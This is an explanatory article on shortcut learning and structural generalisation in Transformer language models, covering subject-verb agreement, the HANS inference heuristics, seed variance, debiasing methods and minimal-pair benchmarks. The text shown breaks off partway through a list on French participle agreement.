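# Shortcut learning and structural generalisation in Transformer language models

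## What counts as a shortcut and what counts as structure

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained computer systems to reach right answers by relying on cues that merely happen to accompany them. In language, such a cue may be a shared word, the nearest noun or a familiar sentence pattern. The system uses these cues in place of structure, the grouping of words into phrases and of phrases into larger phrases, which determines who did what to whom and which verb form goes with which subject. Since about 2016, researchers have tested for shortcuts in neural language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that handles ordinary text well may have learned a rule about phrases that also works on sentences unlike any in its training, or a simpler rule that fails on such sentences. Researchers call the first outcome structural generalisation.

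### Shortcuts, memorisation and plain error

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. Its toy example is a network that classifies pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had classified by location and ignored shape.

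The definition therefore needs two sorts of test. In-distribution items come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution items differ from it in some systematic way. With X for the input and Y for the correct answer, Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the difference as follows:

- in-distribution: P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y)
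- out-of-distribution: P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)

Consider a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. If it answered "star" whenever a picture contained a white pixel, it would misclassify the moons in its training set, since they have white pixels too. If it memorised its training pictures, it would classify those correctly but fail on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both the training pictures and new ones from the same source, and fails only out of distribution, so it can go unnoticed for years.

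Du and colleagues list several cues that language models can use as shortcuts: single words such as "not" that often go with one answer, overlap between two passages, the position of the answer in a text, and style. They report that the accuracy of BERT, a Google model from 2018, drops by more than 20% on language-understanding tasks when the test data is out of distribution. Their survey deals mainly with models of under a billion parameters, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

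### Two rules for one verb

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, and a learner could choose the verb's form using at least two rules. A linear rule uses only word order and makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it. A hierarchical rule uses phrases and makes the verb agree with the head of the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the subject is "the keys to the cabinet" and its head is "keys". The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject.

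| Sentence | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet … here | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets … here | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet … here | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets … here | are | is |

Most English text resembles the top half of the table, or is simpler still, with the subject right next to its verb. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time, to predict from the preceding words whether a verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases. A second network received only the common nouns, without anything that marks phrase structure, and still erred in just 4.2% of cases, so the nouns alone were usually enough to predict the verb's form.

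On sentences where the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, the full network erred in 6.5% of cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. The nouns-only network erred in 46.4%, and the nearest-noun rule, by construction, errs every time. The two networks' error rates differ by about forty percentage points on these sentences, compared with about three on ordinary text.

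Let s be the share of test items on which any two given rules disagree. Their accuracies can differ by at most s. If the rules disagree on one sentence in fifty of ordinary text, the worse rule scores at most two percentage points below the better one. If the data are fully ambiguous, s is zero and the rules tie, however large the test is.

### What a Transformer is

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation called attention mixes information between positions. From the vector at position i the model computes a "query" qᵢ, and from each position j open to it a "key" kⱼ and a "value" vⱼ.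 It multiplies the query with each key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√n) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√n)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here n is the length of the query vector. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and a small network then processes each position separately before the next layer.

Attention computes a grid of weights between positions but does not build a syntax tree. A tree would join "to the cabinet" into one unit, place that unit inside a larger one headed by "keys", and pass the number of "keys" to the verb. Training may produce any pattern of weights that reduces error, so one attention head could learn to link the verb's position to the subject's head noun, and another could learn to link it to the most recent noun.

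Two training objectives are common. Causal models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predict the next token from those before it, and training raises the probability p of the actual next token by lowering −log p. Masked models, such as BERT, fill in hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. Neither objective supplies a parse or a grammatical label. When the nearest noun and the subject have the same number, a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun predicts the same verb as one that matches it to the subject, and both receive the same correction. Developers usually then train the model further on labelled examples of a particular task or on conversations, and those data can contain shortcuts of their own.

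### Testing where the rules part

In these experiments, the researcher finds two rules that both fit the training data, then tests the model on items where the rules give different answers. Some researchers build the training set themselves and leave out every example that would separate the rules, so the data cannot determine which way the model generalises. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, did this with English questions and verb tenses. Only networks with a built-in tree structure showed a consistent bias towards the hierarchical rule in both tasks.

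Other studies take a trained model and write test items on which a suspected shortcut would fail. Web text contains many sentences like the one about the keys, so a model that fails was trained on evidence against the shortcut but did not learn enough from it. Success is harder to interpret than in the controlled design, because the training text may have included something close to the test item.

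An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, illustrate it with points on a graph. A straight line and a wavy curve can both pass through all the points, so a preference for the line must come from something other than the fit. Geirhos and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the training data as well as the architecture, the training objective and the optimisation method. The narrower sense suits experiments with ambiguous data, because every learner in them gets the same examples. Du and colleagues report that standard training favours simple features and that models learn these early; some reading-comprehension models learned their shortcut within the first few training steps.

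How often a model fails matters as well as whether it fails. Suppose a model must choose between two verbs on items where the hierarchical rule and the nearest-noun rule give different answers. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that always follows the nearest noun scores zero. The LSTM's error rate of 6.5% matches none of these. Its choices were close to those of the hierarchical rule, but the wrong noun still had a measurable effect, and much of the later evidence on Transformers shows a similar intermediate pattern.

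### Can represent, does learn, reliably uses

People often conflate three questions when they argue about such results: whether a Transformer can represent a structural rule, whether it learns such a rule in training, and whether it applies the rule reliably once trained.

To find out whether a Transformer can represent a hierarchical rule, theorists treat a language as a set of strings and try to prove whether any setting of the model's parameters would pick out exactly that set. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) summarises Michael Hahn's proof that Transformers cannot recognise balanced brackets of two types, which are nested like clauses inside clauses. But *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) presents a proof that Transformers with infinitely precise numbers are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can. *What Formal Languages Can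 Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) traces seemingly contradictory findings like these to different assumptions about the model. Hahn's limit concerns strings that grow without bound, and the Turing completeness proof assumes infinite precision, which no real machine has. For a sentence of ten or twenty words, neither theorem rules out a hierarchical rule or makes one likely.

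Futrell and Mahowald (2026) stress in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that what training leads to is an empirical matter. A model may never learn a rule it is capable of learning, because a simpler one already accounts for nearly all the text.

Dependable use is the hardest of the three to judge. In figures that Futrell and Mahowald reproduce for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the model always gave the correct verb the higher probability after plural subjects in sentences like the one about the keys, but did so in only 79% of cases after singular subjects. People choose correctly about 85% of the time. Linguists usually attribute human errors to performance (memory, attention, haste) and assume that the speaker's underlying competence is intact. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir have objected that a network has only the error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald answer that what a network's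 internal vectors encode can be separated from what its output stage extracts, and that researchers infer competence from performance in people too. Their answer allows that a network could have competence, but it does not establish that GPT-2's errors in the other 21% of singular cases were only performance errors. Testing that requires looking inside the model or varying the sentences to see what the errors depend on.

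Results also depend on how a model is tested. A model may give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones and still answer badly when asked directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make such explicit judgements.

### Missing structure or the wrong yardstick

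Some researchers conclude from the failures that language models lack the structure. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, argue that language models analyse "flattened" strings of words, whereas the human mind generates hierarchical structures from little input. They also claim that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order, while language models learn them easily. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, add examples from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model of early 2025. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. Given sixteen sentences to judge, it rejected all eleven ungrammatical ones, but also three of the five grammatical ones.

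This last evidence is weak. Murphy and colleagues call their assessment non-systematic, and it tests explicit judgement. One of the three sentences was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul". They defend it by saying that Saul might be a pet offered as a prize, but many human readers would have rejected it too. Another prompt asked about a string of the invented word "glart", and Futrell and Mahowald reply that even they, as linguists, were unsure how to answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the intended answer.

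The argument from flattened strings also fails as it stands. Children hear a stream of sound, but nobody infers that they can represent only sound. Probabilistic grammars that generate trees have existed for decades, so a system can be both statistical and hierarchical. These objections do not refute the claim about inductive bias. Bolhuis and colleagues cite work in which language models learned backward English about as well as normal English, which suggests that the models have no strong bias towards human-like grammar. Their contrast with people is less secure. In a brain-imaging study they rely on, German speakers learned invented rules based on word position as accurately as real rules of Italian and Japanese, and only the pattern of brain activity differed.

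The other camp disputes the standard for what counts as structure. Geirhos and colleagues had granted that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) challenge that choice in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. They see a language as a vast network of constructions, learned pairings of form and function that are sensitive to frequency, similarity and context. Speakers can extend the pattern "<time period> ago" to "three rest stops ago", for example. A general rule for verbs with two objects would allow "Explain him the problem", yet speakers find it odd. Human judgements of grammaticality also come in degrees. One study found that language models matched fixed yes-or-no labels poorly, but when other researchers compared the models' probabilities with people's graded judgements of the same sentences, they found a strong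 positive correlation.

That is a good reason to distrust a test that counts every departure from an exact rule as a failure, but it is a weaker defence of a model that writes "the keys to the cabinet is". Weissweiler and colleagues allow for rule-like constructions as a limiting case, and subject-verb agreement is about as rule-like as English gets. People make the same mistake at a measurable rate, so human scores on the same sentences are a fairer standard than either demanding perfection or excusing every error.

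## Natural language inference: judging by shared words

Agreement tests look at the form of a single verb, while natural language inference tests whether a system can identify what follows from a whole sentence. The system is given a premise and a hypothesis and chooses a label: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" has the same words as the first premise but does not entail that hypothesis. A system that uses the grammar to determine who paid whom gets both pairs right, but one that answers "entailment" whenever the sentences share their words gets only the first pair right.

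The usual training set is MNLI, a 2018 collection of about 393,000 labelled pairs. Paid online workers received a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit the labels. Their habits left patterns called annotation artefacts, such as the frequent "not" in contradictions. Models that see only the hypothesis do far better than chance on such datasets, although the label is supposed to depend on both sentences. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suspect that workers also saved effort by reusing the premise's words in entailed hypotheses.

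Newer datasets have the same problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference questions about Southeast Asian culture, tests a rule that uses only word overlap. The rule labels the pairs with the most overlap "entailment", the middle group "contradiction" and the rest "neutral". It scored 57% on the unfiltered data, where guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%. After filtering, it scored 54% on the normal version of the dataset and 40% on the hard version.

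### Three heuristics and a test set

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) names three shortcuts that a model could learn from MNLI and introduces a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to detect them.

| Heuristic | A model that follows it accepts | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
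| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. The lexical overlap heuristic ignores word order, and the subsequence heuristic is a linear rule. The constituent heuristic uses phrase structure, since a model must recognise "the artist slept" as a clause to apply it. It is still a shortcut because it ignores the word "if". Evidence that a model represents phrases therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

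Training on MNLI does little to discourage these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could classify those correctly with a second shortcut based on negation. The 261 pairs make up 0.07% of the training set, so misclassifying all of them would barely lower a model's training accuracy.

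HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs from thirty templates, ten for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. Any noun in the vocabulary can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. Templates that depend on a particular verb pattern use only verbs that occur in that pattern at least fifty times in MNLI. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, "non-entailment", so guessing scores 50%.

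BERT was first trained to predict hidden words (pretraining) and then trained further on MNLI (fine-tuning). It scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It got none of the pairs right in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". An older network called SPINN did no better overall, scoring 2%, 6% and 11% on the same three categories. SPINN receives a parse tree of each sentence as part of its input, but this did not make it use the sentence's structure for this task.

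People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors differed from BERT's. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were almost equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), whereas BERT nearly always erred by answering "entailment". This suggests that BERT was following a rule, while the workers were inattentive or found the sentences difficult.

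These results do not show that BERT's 84% on MNLI came from the same rule. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and found that they make up only about 0.6% of the dataset. BERT may have used a graded version of the rule, in which more overlap makes "entailment" more likely, but HANS cannot test this because all its pairs have complete overlap.

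### One hundred runs of the same model

The BERT scores above come from a single fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the fine-tuning one hundred times from the same pretrained BERT. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer on top of BERT.

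All hundred runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two agreed on 93% of the labels on average. But their accuracy on the HANS items that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic ranged from 5% to 55%.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Subject with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
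| Clause after "if" or "unless" | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Some variation in accuracy between runs comes only from which items happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a thousand fine-tuning runs of BERT on a paraphrase task. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution. The choice of items cannot explain most of the spread on HANS. With 1,000 items per template, it contributes a standard deviation of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or 1.6 points, while the standard deviation across runs on swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

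The runs had found different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work which found that the same hundred models fall into two groups. One group made some use of syntax on the overlap items, and the other treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the training error for every setting of the weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one such low point over many others, so chance decides where a run ends up. They kept the pretraining fixed and expected even more variation if it varied too. Networks trained from scratch on ambiguous data also differ from seed to seed.

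A claim about BERT based on one run may therefore be true of only one seed. The first HANS study found 0% on swapped subjects and objects, but a different seed could have given 66%. Comparisons between single runs are even less reliable. If two training methods are equally good and each is run once, the difference between their scores on these pairs will have a standard deviation of about 24 points (17 × √2). Averaging ten runs of each method reduces this to about 8 points. However, all hundred runs failed on passives, so that failure does not depend on the seed.

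### Adding pairs that break the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to add training examples on which the heuristics fail. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, and BERT then scored about 100% on every part of HANS. To check whether it had memorised the templates, they withheld some of them from training. BERT did well on certain withheld types, rising from 8% to 84% on pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors". But on withheld passive premises that entail their hypothesis, its score fell from 100% to 0%. The added examples included only passive premises that do not entail their hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of answering "no" to any passive premise.

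Min and colleagues used far fewer examples to test two explanations of the failure. If BERT lacks the syntactic knowledge, it would need many examples of each construction. If it has the knowledge but has not learned that inference requires it, a few examples of one construction should help with others. The researchers took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled the result as not entailed. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT fifteen times with each amount.

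Adding 1,215 pairs raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 28% to 73%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the new pairs did not contain, from 33% to 83% for premises with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% for those with prepositional phrases. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not reliably improve accuracy. These results favour the second explanation, because about a thousand mechanically altered sentences are very unlikely to have taught BERT to recognise relative clauses.

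The 45-point gain on non-entailed overlap items overstates the improvement, because the model also became more likely to predict non-entailment. Its accuracy on entailed overlap items fell from 96% to 77%, so average accuracy across entailed and non-entailed items rose by 13 points, from 62% to 75%. For the subsequence and constituent heuristics, the same average rose by only about two points.

After the augmentation, BERT accepted 67% of the passive pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It accepted 87% of those in which it does not follow, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". These results fit a rule like "the subject of the premise must remain the subject". Such a rule is structural, since it requires finding the subject.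 It works for active sentences but fails for passives, where the subject is not the one who acts. The augmentation thus seems to have led BERT to use some structure it already represented, without teaching it who did what to whom.

### Giving less weight to easy examples

A second family of methods adds no data and changes how much the model learns from each pair. In the version called product of experts, researchers first train a deliberately limited model that sees only cues such as word overlap. They then train the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities for each label y, given a pair x:

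p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) · p_biased(y | x)

If the limited model is already nearly certain of the right label, the product is close to one whatever the main model predicts, and the main model learns almost nothing from that pair. Pairs on which the cue misleads have a large effect. After training the researchers discard the limited model. In a related method the main model learns how far to rely on the limited one, and in another the researchers give extra weight to examples that are hard to learn, without naming a cue. Min and colleagues collected the HANS scores of these methods and set them beside their own:

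| Training of BERT | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 28% | 5% | 13% | 57% |
| 1,215 inverted pairs added | 77% | 73% | 23% | 18% | 62% |
| Product of experts | 94% | 62% | 19% | 30% | 67% |
| Learned mixture with a biased model | 68% | 77% | 45% | 60% | 69% |
| Extra weight on hard examples | 77% | 82% | 41% | 61% | 74% |

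Reweighting helped with all three heuristics, and more evenly than the inverted pairs did. But it can only amplify evidence already in the training set. MNLI has just 58 pairs that contradict the constituent heuristic, so a model trained with heavy weight on them may learn something peculiar to those pairs. Most versions of reweighting also require the researcher to know the shortcut in advance.

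*UNMASK* (2026) addresses that last limitation with a method that automatically searches a dataset for shortcuts and then applies product of experts. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items rose from 10% to 54%, while MNLI accuracy fell by about one point. A simpler search based on single words reached 40%, but the 14-point difference could easily be chance, because the 54% is a mean over three seeds with a standard deviation of 19 points and the simpler search ran with only one seed.

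### More pretraining

A larger model with more pretraining might avoid the shortcut without special treatment. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI, with five seeds each. BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, and a larger BERT scored 71.4%. RoBERTa-large, which is similar in size to the larger BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. A BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

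Their BERT beat the earlier 57% because they trained it for longer. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model took much longer to learn the rare pairs that contradict the shortcut than to learn the rest. Developers commonly stop training when the ordinary test score stops improving, which is too early for HANS.

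To find the source of the improvement, Tu and colleagues removed from MNLI the non-entailed pairs with the highest word overlap. When the cut reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models fell to roughly chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. After the cut, the overlap rule fit the training data almost as well as the correct rule, and the pretrained models followed the overlap rule. Pretraining had made them better at learning from a few hundred counterexamples, but had not given them a strong enough preference for structure to learn the correct rule without any counterexamples.

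Other results from the study support this. The researchers counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 85% of them are of the lexical overlap type. The smaller RoBERTa scored 88.5% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but only 70.0% on constituents and 63.9% on subsequences. Pretraining also helped little on PAWS, a set of question pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings ("Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"). Scores there stayed between 36% and 43%. When the researchers trained the models directly on HANS examples, all of them soon reached 100%, but on PAWS they struggled to reach 90%. The PAWS sentences are about twice as long and have deeper parse trees. A high score on HANS may therefore mainly show that a model has learned a few simple templates.

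### Training that looks at gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose a way to detect shortcut examples during training. Every training example s has a gradient g_s, which determines how the model's weights would change to fit that example better. The method compares it with g_V, the average gradient on a separate validation set. It also measures R(s), the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning steps before it. The two measures give a score and a weight:

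A(s) = cos(g_s, g_V)

S(s) = α · max(0, τ_A − A(s)) + β · max(0, R(s) − τ_R)

w(s) = exp(−λ · S(s))

τ_A and τ_R are thresholds, and α, β and λ set the strength of the effect. An example gets a low weight if learning from it would not help on the validation set, or if the model would learn mostly the answer from it. A further step, "gradient surgery", removes the parts of suspect examples' gradients that the method classifies as harmful.

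On items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, reported accuracy rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%. Reweighting alone reached 40.1% and surgery alone 40.5%.

These numbers come from three artificial tasks, so they do not bear directly on language. Cao and colleagues tested a model of 3.2 million parameters, and each task had two possible answers and 2,000 training examples. In one, the task is to determine whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5. They did not test on HANS or any other inference data. All 500 validation examples follow the true rule, so they give the method a steady signal of the right generalisation. None of the eleven comparison methods adds those 500 examples to the training data, which would be the natural control. To apply the method to natural language inference, a developer would first have to assemble a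 validation set free of the shortcut, and could then also train on it. The result shows that gradients can steer a small model away from a known wrong rule, but not that the method teaches sentence structure.

### Where the shortcut forms inside BERT

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) looked for the point at which the heuristics appear. They fine-tuned a 24-layer BERT on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI pairs. At each stage they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct label from the model's internal vectors. If correct labels can be predicted from the vectors on MNLI but not on HANS, the vectors are organised around the heuristics.

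| MNLI pairs used in fine-tuning | Probe accuracy on MNLI | Probe accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |

The pretrained model showed no sign of the heuristics, but its scores were so close to random guessing that any sign would have been hard to detect. The result was clearer for DeBERTa, a newer model, which scored 68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS before fine-tuning. The gap between MNLI and HANS scores appeared somewhere between 1,000 and 8,000 fine-tuning pairs and did not widen after that. It arose mostly in the last five layers, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of MNLI and HANS pairs.

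After 16,000 pairs, the probe predicted the right label for 72% of HANS items, while the model's own answers were close to chance. This fits the explanation favoured by Min and colleagues, that fine-tuning leaves the relevant information in place but does not connect it to the answer. However, the probe trains on labelled HANS examples, so it may have learned part of the task from them. A second probe, which uses no labels and looks for directions in which a statement and its negation get opposite values, stayed near chance on HANS. The results show that a trained classifier can use the information in BERT, but they do not establish that BERT knows the answer.

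### Large prompted models

Users of current language models rarely fine-tune them on MNLI. They prompt them instead, so the models do not learn the task from that dataset's artefacts. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each hypothesis follows from its premise, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, and adding five worked examples to the prompt did not raise the HANS score. They cite a HANS score of 75% for the older GPT-3.5. A fine-tuned BERT, which they reran with ten seeds, averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for about 95% of the pairs.

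GPT-4o thus did better than the online workers of 2019 and clearly worse than the linguists. Its overall score does not show whether the remaining errors come from word overlap, but another part of the experiment suggests that they may. When Min, Yang and Wein added to each sentence a graph of its meaning, the HANS score rose to 87% and the MNLI score fell to 75%. The graphs made small differences between sentences more conspicuous, and GPT-4o answered "no" more often on both sets. More "no" answers can raise the HANS score only if many of the earlier errors were false "yes" answers, as the overlap heuristic predicts. The higher HANS score is not evidence of better understanding, since the same shift towards "no" lowered the MNLI score. HANS has also been public since 2019, so its templates may have appeared in the training text of later models.

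Fine-tuning can bring the shortcut back in large models too. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, large language models often gave the correct answer a low probability on HANS pairs where high word overlap suggests the wrong label. Fine-tuning on data rebalanced so that overlap no longer helped predict the label made these low probabilities much rarer.

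## Grammatical minimal pairs and subject-verb agreement

A model may mislabel an inference question because it struggles with the task, even if it handles the grammar correctly. Minimal pairs avoid this problem by testing grammar without a separate task. A researcher takes two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability to. The method requires no fine-tuning or instructions, because pretraining already teaches a language model to assign probabilities to text. It does require access to those probabilities, so researchers mostly use it on models with public weights.

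### Scoring a pair

A causal model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The probability of a sentence s is the product of these:

P(s) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model passes a minimal pair when it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence than to the unacceptable one. Its score is the percentage of pairs it passes, and guessing gives 50%.

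Take "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The first five words are identical, so they contribute the same factor, c, to both products. Suppose that after these words a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" a probability of 0.02. Suppose also that "here" gets 0.010 after "are" and 0.012 after "is". Then:

P(… are here) = c × 0.06 × 0.010 = 0.00060c

P(… is here) = c × 0.02 × 0.012 = 0.00024c

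The model passes because the acceptable sentence is 2.5 times as probable as the unacceptable one. It would also pass with a ratio of 1.01, so accuracy does not measure how strong the preference is.

Sentences are compared in pairs because the probability of a single sentence is a poor measure of its grammaticality. Length, rare words and unusual content all lower the probability, so "The ospreys are moulting" could easily get a lower one than "The keys is here". In a well-made pair, these influences are nearly the same for both sentences and largely cancel out. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) stresses that whoever builds the pairs must control for length and word frequency, or the influences won't cancel out.

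### From one verb to 67,000 pairs

Linzen and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.83% with an LSTM trained only to predict the number of a verb. They also trained a similar network to predict the next word, as language models do, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of each verb. Its error rate was 6.78%, higher than that of the network given only the nouns. The errors were concentrated in sentences with an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. On a sample of sentences with one attractor, the small language model was wrong 32.6% of the time, and a Google model with about a billion parameters, among the best of its day, was wrong 28.5% of the time. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough for a network to learn agreement.

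Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, to predict the next word in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. Their test included nonsense sentences such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where neither meaning nor familiar word combinations help. The networks still predicted long-distance agreement reliably, and in Italian they came close to human performance.

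*The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs* (BLiMP), released by Alex Warstadt and colleagues in 2020, covers twelve English grammatical phenomena, including agreement, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists. Early Transformers such as GPT-2 handled agreement reliably but struggled with words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context, and with limits on which part of a sentence a question can ask about. BLiMP has since become a standard test, including for small models trained on about as many words as a child hears.

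People's pooled judgements matched BLiMP's labels in 96.4% of cases. This is the usual human baseline, though a single person might score lower. A model that scored 100% would agree with the labels more closely than people do, so differences between models near the top of the scale are hard to interpret.

Templates also narrow what a test covers. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* criticises BLiMP's sentences for their low structural diversity and implausible meanings. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) argues that agreement tests had relied on a few hand-chosen verbs, which gave an inaccurate picture of how far models generalise. It proposes two other measures. The first gives equal weight to a much wider set of verbs, and it showed that models still had trouble with verbs that were unlikely in the context. The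 second calculates how likely a model is to produce a correctly conjugated verb, and models did well on it. A model can therefore write nearly faultless text without having a rule that extends to every verb.

### How high a shortcut can score

Suppose that neighbouring words are enough to solve 70% of the pairs in a test, and that a model has learned nothing that would help with the other 30%. If it guesses on those, its accuracy is

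0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85

Here, a model with no grammar beyond the immediate context would score 85%, and the total alone would suggest a good command of grammar with some lapses. Identifying the items a shortcut can solve and reporting the others separately avoids this.

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, did this for French. They tested agreement between a past participle and its object, which French requires when the object comes first. In "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" (the offers that the directors have accepted), the participle is plural because "offres" is plural. The object is never right next to the participle, which makes this harder than most subject-verb agreement. They took about 68,500 sentences from a collection of French books and tried four simple rules on them. The participle could agree with:

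- the first noun (69.5% correct)
- the last noun before it (88.6%)
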